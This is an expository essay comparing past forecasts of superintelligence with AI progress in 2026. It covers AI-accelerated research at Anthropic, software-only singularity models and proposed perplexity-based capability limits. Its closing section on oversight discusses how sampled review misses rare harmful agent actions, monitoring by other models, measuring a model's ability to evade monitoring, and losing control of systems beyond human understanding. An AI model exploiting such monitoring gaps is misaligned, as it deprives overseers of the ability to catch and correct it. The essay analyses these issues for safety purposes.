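In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

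The predicted date was clearly wrong, and no model of late 2026 meets the definition, since METR's staff still rate the best ones as borderline at designing evaluations. The prediction of an intelligence explosion is conditional and remains untested.

Good was much closer on the design. He assumed a huge artificial neural network that worked in parallel and used an ordinary computer for formal work. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and it would need ordinary language so that a teacher could instruct it quickly. This description fits a language model with tools fairly well. Good argued for parallel processing because the brain does vastly more at once than an ordinary computer, even though computer parts would be perhaps a million times faster than neurons. He allowed that reliable components might make parallel processing unnecessary.

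He also correctly identified the main difficulty of memory as recalling the right statement at the right moment. A person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, he wrote, and a machine of the 1960s could already store that many. (Landauer's estimate of a billion bits works out to 100 bits per statement.) Today's models can store far more than a person and still get obscure facts wrong.

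Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers working closely together, with the computer providing speed and accuracy and the person providing imagination. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this division, since Alpöge guided the search, but Claude supplied a crucial idea. The October proofs that came from a single prompt don't fit it at all. Good recognized that the division might not be clear, because an idea that takes imagination from an amateur chess player is routine for a master. Mathematicians now disagree in much the same way about whether the models' proofs took imagination or were routine.

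### How long machines stay at human level

Good guessed that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, doubling its cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also expected AI to spend little time at human level, comparing it to a train that would probably rush straight through "Humanville Station". He described the transition to superintelligence as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries), and considered a slow transition the least likely.

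Nobody can yet time the whole transition, because models have reached human level in different skills at different times, but single skills are easier to time. In mathematics, language models went from contest problems for gifted teenagers to a well-known open conjecture in ten months. In forecasting, bots almost caught up with professionals within a year but have not yet surpassed them. Bostrom's moderate case fits mathematics well, but it is not yet clear whether it fits other skills.

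Nick Bostrom compared several routes to superintelligence, including brain emulation, biological enhancement of people and better organisations, and thought AI the most likely to get there first. That looks right so far, because AI has advanced much further than the other routes, though it hasn't reached superintelligence.

Bostrom was less successful on language. He repeated a common view that understanding language as well as an adult is "AI-complete", meaning that anyone who achieved it would already have human-level AI or be very close to it. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote fluently on almost any subject and passed a simulated bar exam, but METR estimated its time horizon on software tasks at only about five minutes. Whether GPT-4 understood language in Bostrom's sense is debatable.

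He also pointed out that an AI might reach human level before reading the internet, then improve very quickly by reading it. Language models were instead trained on internet text from the start and got most of their ability from it, so this possible source of a sudden jump has largely been used up.

### Thinking, seeing and moving

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. His later essay *The Universal Robot* (1991) reports that in the early 1970s reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen. When researchers connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

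Moravec argued that people find walking easier than algebra because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to see and move, whereas abstract thought is recent.

The contrast still holds for movement. A model can settle a famous conjecture, but no robot is known to have wired a new house by itself. The contrast holds much less well for perception. By 2015 neural networks made fewer errors than a trained person on a standard test of sorting photographs into categories, a decade before any language model solved a famous open problem. Moravec was also writing about reasoning in narrow tasks with fixed rules. Open-ended reasoning in ordinary language proved far harder than draughts, and it came after good image recognition.

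The amount of available data explains this order better than evolution does. Developers had millions of labelled photographs and then trillions of words, but nobody has recorded the forces in an electrician's fingers on anything like that scale. If the data explanation is right, robots should improve quickly once companies have collected enough data, which the evolutionary explanation gives no reason to expect.

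Moravec also estimated that matching the brain takes about ten trillion operations a second, at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. A $700 graphics card reached it in 2017, so his hardware forecast was too cautious. But the card did not make a computer as capable as a person, which shows that computing power alone was not enough.

### Copies, services and collectives

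Three later writers thought less about a single brilliant machine than about what happens when software can do a person's work.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that brain emulations, or "ems", would arrive within about a century and before any other AI of human ability. He then used standard economics and social science to work out the consequences. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and would typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. An em could copy itself to do a job, and the copy, called a "spur", would work for a few hours and then end or retire.

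Hanson doubted that ordinary software would reach human ability before brain emulations did. Experienced AI researchers had told him that their fields had covered only 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, which implied another two to four centuries. Within a decade, language models have made that extrapolation look badly wrong. Brain emulation has hardly begun. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating one would take more than a wiring diagram.

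Some of the consequences Hanson predicted have appeared without brain emulation, because they follow from copying. Copies of a few models do an enormous amount of work, and an agent often starts a temporary copy of itself for one part of a job. But an em, or emulated brain, would remember a whole career and keep learning, while an instance of a model has broad training but often no memory of earlier work. Hanson's book is therefore a poor guide to how well each copy does its job.

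Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence had to be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described, without giving dates, a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task. One of those services would develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler was right about how AI would speed up research. OpenAI's research organisation in 2026 looks quite like his picture, with agents working mostly on limited tasks while people set the priorities. He was only partly right about the form AI would take, because the services are less separate than he suggested. The same few general models write code, read contracts and prove theorems. Companies also sell agents that act for a user across many accounts, which is closer to the single assistant he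 thought unnecessary.

Of the earlier writers, the AI researcher Richard Ngo came closest to predicting the present situation, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He expected that a developer who had trained one AGI could run a great many copies of it, and he suggested thinking of the copies together as a collective AGI. He also expected the copies to learn from one another, as people do through culture, and to help build their successors. He argued that the most useful systems would be those that could generalise to new tasks, and gave GPT-3 as an early example.

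The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that many copies of a model working together can finish work that one copy couldn't finish in the same time, though copies still often coordinate badly. Ngo's prediction was about AGIs, and people disagree about whether any current model is one, so the prediction is not strictly confirmed. But developers already use their models in the way Ngo predicted.

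### Dated forecasts from AI researchers

These books and essays mostly give no dates for when AI would reach particular abilities. The best source of such dates is a series of surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which had responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues.

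Each respondent considered a few milestones and gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows how many years after the survey the average reached 50%.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | About on time |
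| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2016 | 2024 | About three years early |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 2016 | 2024 | Late |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Play a new computer game as well as a novice within ten minutes | 2016 | 2028 | Met early for some simple games |
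| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Still open |
| Devise and prove theorems for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Partly met, 19 years early |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 24 years early |

DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best student that year got 90. The row on theorems is only partly met because the survey's wording requires a system to come up with the theorems as well, and people posed most of the problems that models solved in 2026. Respondents in 2016 expected that milestone in 2059. The last row requires a solution without further human input, so the Riemann proof doesn't count, but the October results from single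 prompts appear to count.

Writing, programming and especially mathematics came earlier than experts expected, while manual work came later. Experts also got the order wrong. In 2023, survey respondents expected a robot to wire a house five years before AI could produce publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous problem.

Even a well-judged 50% date should often be too early or too late. The same respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. If their forecast for famous mathematics problems had a similar spread, they thought a solution by 2026 was possible but gave it less than a 10% chance.

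AI researchers also misjudged how soon AI would affect their own profession. In 2016, those educated in North America expected surgeons to be automated in 41 years and AI researchers in about 124. Those from Europe and Asia also put AI researchers last. When respondents were asked in 2023 which existing job would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing or mathematics. One reasonable argument for this order is that AI that could do all of AI research might soon learn to do everything else. The order could still prove right, since neither surgery nor AI research has been fully automated, but agents already do a large amount of work in AI research.

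The dates depended on how the questions were worded, which makes any single date less reliable. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which an event would reach fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second's was 34. The combined date was 2047 for every task but 2116 for every occupation. The difference between mathematics and laundry is more reliable, because respondents answered both questions in the same format.

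A biased sample is a smaller worry. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates, although the preprint shows that people in industry were considerably less likely to reply.

Forecasts changed little until language models became widely known. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also been surveyed in 2016. They now expected several near-term milestones sooner, but their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change small enough to be due to chance. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected date for AI to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. According to AI Impacts, the date for automating AI researchers moved 25 years earlier.

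### Cotra's forecast

More recent forecasts can look out of date before anyone can check them. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

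By March 5 METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had forecast for the end of the year. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra wrote that her forecast looked much too low, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra gave up than to the one that replaced it. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR had changed to a harder set of tasks by then and Cotra had doubted that anyone could measure the longer horizon. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain. Her account is good evidence of how quickly expectations were changing, but weaker evidence that her first forecast was wrong.

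Other forecasters did reasonably well over short periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that AI was speeding up software research less than the group's own AI 2027 scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Forecasters with strong records said 2028, and the public said 2037.

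### Where "jagged" comes from

The word "jagged", which none of these writers used for an uneven profile, comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In that study, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues divided 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group into groups with and without GPT-4. On 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

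The researchers chose another task because it was just beyond what the model could do. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they read the interviews closely. About 84% of those without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The frontier is the boundary between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

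One objection is that any mind looks jagged when measured against another. Compared with a model, people are uneven too, since they can fold a shirt but can't recite a book they have just read. If a model does one task 90 times as fast as a person and another at a third of the person's speed, its speed relative to the person varies by a factor of 270, and so does the person's speed relative to the model. Jaggedness in this sense describes how the two differ, so it doesn't show that the model is defective.

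The term is still meaningful despite this objection. People are much less uneven when compared with one another. Psychologists have known for more than a century that someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, so an employer can learn a good deal about a candidate from a few questions. The same inference is risky with a model, and the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand problem made that mistake. A model can also be uneven by its own standard, as when it answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when it is reworded.

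Comparing models with humans also matters in practice because employers designed most jobs around people. If a job has ten necessary parts and a model does nine superbly but can't do the tenth, it can't do the job alone. But employers can divide the work differently, into pieces that suit the models' strengths.

### Why fluent language came before independent work

Models had fluent language and wide knowledge years before they could work reliably on their own, which is the biggest departure from what Good and Bostrom expected. The 2016 survey respondents predicted this order more accurately. They expected machines to write good school essays by 2026 and do research mathematics decades later, although they expected them to fold laundry and assemble LEGO before either.

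One explanation is that the training data includes a lot of finished writing from the internet but few complete records of how somebody did a month's work, including the false starts and the conversations with colleagues. Ngo similarly argued in 2020 that a chief executive's job takes too long and provides too few examples for anyone to train a system on it directly.

Conversation hides a model's mistakes because the user reads each reply and corrects it before going on. An agent has to detect its own errors, and these compound over many steps, so a model that seems excellent in conversation can still fail most long tasks.

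Patel's explanation is that models can't learn on the job. That fits work people learn over months, but it can't be the main reason GPT-4 failed at ten-minute tasks, which a newcomer can finish without learning anything lasting.

The rapid progress since 2024 favours the first two explanations. Once developers began training models on whole tasks and rewarding the result, time horizons grew from minutes to more than a day, even though continual learning remained unsolved. Progress was also fastest on tasks that a program can score.

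## Whether superintelligence is coming first through speed and numbers

Language models became fast and numerous well before they became reliable, so one might expect the first superintelligence to be a vast number of quick but fairly ordinary minds, with better thinking to follow. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Models already exceed people in speed and in the number of copies that can work at once.
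2. They trail the best people in some of the work a superintelligence would have to do.
3. Extra computing power adds speed and copies more readily than it improves thinking.

The conclusion is that the first system to broadly surpass people will do so through speed and numbers. The premises are mostly true, but they don't establish the conclusion, because running a system faster doesn't give it a necessary ability it lacks.

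### How well the premises hold

Models write many times faster than people read, and a large developer can run millions of copies at once. This advantage in speed and numbers is much smaller on finished work, because people have to check the results and redo the work that fails. Models also don't yet meet Bostrom's definitions of speed or collective superintelligence, both of which require ability across many fields.

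The evidence that models trail people mainly concerns judgment and lasting learning. OpenAI's agents fail or need help on about half of the three-hour tasks they receive, and METR's staff hadn't found any AI-designed evaluation useful. Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models' weak learning makes them less productive. But such gaps can close quickly, as in forecasting, where the professionals' lead almost disappeared within about a year.

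The premise about computing power clearly holds for numbers, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies. Speed is harder to increase, since a faster copy needs faster memory or a larger share of the chips. Extra thinking time improves answers even more slowly. On some of the tests where it helps most, a tenfold increase raises scores by about ten points. However, developers also improve thinking through better training methods, which more chips alone don't provide. METR's time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. These figures measure different things, but they provide no evidence that quality is falling behind numbers.

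### What extra speed and copies can't fix

Suppose a model can do nine-tenths of a research project but not the rest. By Amdahl's law, making the model faster can speed up the project at most tenfold, and the project would never finish without a person to do the remaining tenth.

How soon a model becomes a speed superintelligence therefore depends on its weakest necessary ability. It has to reach human level at everything, including designing evaluations and learning a job over several years, and those are improvements in quality. Because the model would already be fast and easy to copy, it would become a speed superintelligence as soon as it made the last of these improvements. By then it would also be ahead of specialists in parts of mathematics, so the first superintelligence would be fast, numerous and, in some fields, a better thinker than humans.

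Speed and numbers can sometimes make up for weaker thinking, as when a proof checker picks one correct proof out of a thousand attempts. Without a reliable check, adding more copies of a model soon stops helping, because the copies tend to share their mistakes. Speed and numbers therefore help least with work that can't be reliably checked, which is also the work at which models are weakest.

Speed and numbers help most in fields where answers can be checked, and better thinking has arrived in those fields too. For example, the amount of computation doesn't explain the 3SUM result. It is reasonable to say that quality superintelligence is arriving first in such fields, if "superintelligence" means something narrower than Bostrom's definition.

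His categories also fit machines less well than they fit people. An operator can have a model reason for an hour, or make a thousand attempts and return the one that passes a test. Someone who sees only the answer would think a single, better mind had produced it. To tell the forms apart, one can convert the system's total tokens into human thinking time and ask whether a specialist with that much time would do as well. If so, speed and numbers can explain the result. The conversion is crude, but it prevents people from counting the same advantage twice.

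### How small differences in skill compound

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives a reason to expect quality of reasoning to matter most on large projects. People break a project into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and spends twice as long on each takes four times as long to finish. A project that occupies many people for years has more than two levels of steps, so the differences compound further.

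The essay illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One way to find the fly's total distance is to add up its shorter and shorter trips, which requires summing an infinite series. It is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly gave the answer at once and explained that he had summed the series, so a fast enough thinker can sometimes use a longer method and still answer quickly.

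On a large project even a big advantage in speed can run out. If a model works s times as fast as an expert but loses a factor of c at each of n levels of planning, its overall advantage is

s ÷ c^n.

A model that works 20 times as fast as an expert but loses a factor of two at each level is only 1.25 times as fast over four levels, and slower than the expert over five. If it loses only a factor of 1.2 at each level, it is still eight times as fast over five. A modest improvement in planning can therefore increase overall speed more than much faster chips would. The formula probably exaggerates the effect, because a bad plan at one level doesn't always make the next level worse.

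The essay's estimate of how much a superintelligent system would speed up AI research is less certain. The speedup might be threefold if progress comes from a steady succession of routine experiments, or a thousandfold if people regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in existing data. A million copies of Einstein would also get in each other's way, and many would spend their time on routine work or waiting for results.

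### How each form could create the others

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could develop the technology to create the other two, so all three could achieve the same things in the long run. He thought they might differ in what they could do directly, and tentatively considered quality the most capable form, because some problems may be beyond any number of lesser minds.

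If each form of superintelligence can create the others, the order in which they appear matters mainly until the first has done so. A large population of fast agents might need a few months to develop a better thinker, or several decades. AI research is the best place to look for evidence of how long this would take, because companies already use their models to build better ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

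In 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

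The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

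Overall, METR estimates a roughly twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

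Readers can't check these conclusions because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that models' judgment is improving twice as fast.

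Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Why a twofold gain takes so much labour

A doubling seems small compared with the amount of work AI does at these companies. OpenAI's agents ran for three workdays for every workday a human worked, and Anthropic reported that by August Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Patel. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2024.

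Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the figure still implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a great deal of extra labour might only double the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software must contribute three units to double the total to four, so its progress has to triple. If software had contributed twice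 as much as computing power to begin with, its progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour, L, and on the computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

software progress = √(L × C).

If C stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase is four to nine times when the acceleration begins, and about ten times now, because researchers use up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

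By this equation, the labour needed rises quickly with further acceleration. In the example above, making overall progress four times as fast would require seven units of software progress a year, and so 49 times the original labour. Tens of times more machine labour is no longer hard to imagine, but the agents would have to be good enough for all of it to count.

Cotra's tenfold increase is a gain in speed rather than in numbers. Each researcher in effect gets ten days of work done per day, which is far better than having ten colleagues who need instructions and meetings. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration" and describes even a fourfold increase as very unlikely at the time.

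The labour estimate may be too high, because Anthropic probably didn't keep the computing power for experiments at its old level. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company gains from giving them more chips to test their ideas on. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a slightly different equation, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. If both inputs triple, progress triples, so a threefold gain in labour would be enough to triple progress when computing power triples too. AI would then account for 55% of that part of the acceleration. METR's 80% would split into 44% for AI and 36% for experiments.

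The weakness of this calculation is that extra chips are scarce, and Anthropic may have to take them from training or customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, reports that AI would deserve the full 80% if the marginal cost of computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

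That is roughly what one would expect if more agents could write code and try more ideas, but progress was still limited by the supply of good ideas and of chips to test them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Progress can keep accelerating even if each extra unit of labour speeds it up by less.

### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 depends on AI first matching the best human AI researchers, within a couple of years and possibly within months. Part of his argument is that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works. A system that is very good at solving well-defined problems but poor at asking new questions is therefore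 more useful to an AI company than to mathematicians.

Patel also mentions an unfinished essay by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If such missed opportunities are common, the thousandfold scenario in *Intermediate Superintelligence* becomes more plausible. But testing a training method can take far more computing than checking a proof by computer. A test may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one.

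Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In the November podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an explosion in its own progress within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects systems in 2027 that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

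The main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, developers have a fixed pool of chips and little new outside data. Better AI uses those resources more efficiently to make even better AI, and the cycle continues until it has produced something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario. Patel's forecast depends on it more heavily, because he expects automated research to produce a great deal of progress in one year.

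A simple model shows what has to be true for the cycle to speed up. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^r times as efficient. On a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research labour. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, and the tenth takes more than 14 times as long as the first.

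This leaves out experiments. If labour doubles while experiments stay the same, Cotra's equation gives only 1.4 times as much research, and r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software also makes experiments take less compute, so the threshold probably lies between 1 and 2. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have helped outsiders estimate r.

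In Bostrom's terms, Patel and Erdil disagree about whether speed and numbers can produce quality without many more chips. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's result makes that possibility harder to dismiss, but it covers a doubling over one year in which computing power also grew, so it can't show how long the cycle would continue on a fixed set of chips.

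### Whether one number can measure capability

AI companies have also begun to discuss limits on capability, which would require a way to measure it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in September to slow down. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

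Loss is the average of the −log p penalty used in pretraining, and perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, so lower perplexity should indicate greater general ability.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits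 "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese article on the reply, lists the figures for several OpenAI models.

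| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on this index of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the loss by adjusting their training data or the format of the test, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

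Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss. If a model has a total loss of 900 on a text of 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.90 per token. If the same text were divided into 1,300 tokens and the total loss stayed the same, the average would be 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window for new abilities. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would correct for the difference in tokens.

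Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only limit, and Pachocki didn't propose that it should be. Loss has an advantage over most tests because it keeps falling after models reach the top scores on them, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls loss a good candidate for one measure among others. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research.

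Even a combined index reduces a model's uneven abilities to one number, so two models can have the same score when one is much better at mathematics and the other at judgment. Neither loss nor the index measures how fast a model runs or how many copies are running. A company could stay within limits on loss and the index and still run ten million copies of its model instead of ten thousand.

### Consequences for oversight

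Fast, numerous systems produce more work than people can review. If one person supervises three agents that each write 100 tokens a second without pause, it would take 57 people reading continuously to keep up. Reviewing a sample saves time but easily misses rare events. If agents take a million actions a day and one is harmful, a reviewer who looks at a random 1% has a 1% chance of seeing it. Companies can use other models to monitor everything, or run fewer copies and make them wait for approval.

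Systems that reason better than people cause a different problem, because a person may read every word of a plan and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. Running the system more slowly doesn't help. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm an argument that nobody understands, but no such program exists for a research strategy or a law.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI focus mainly on this second problem in a proposal they published on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would loosen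 the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

The two problems can also occur together. The mathematician Daniel Litt describes such a case in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026). In his scenario, which he says is not a prediction, AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and produces an enormous number of results, yet mathematical progress stalls.

AI research may reach that point sooner than mathematics, since its results are harder to check and companies keep many of them secret. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled progress, and the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Cotra had no part, agrees with the company that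 catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.
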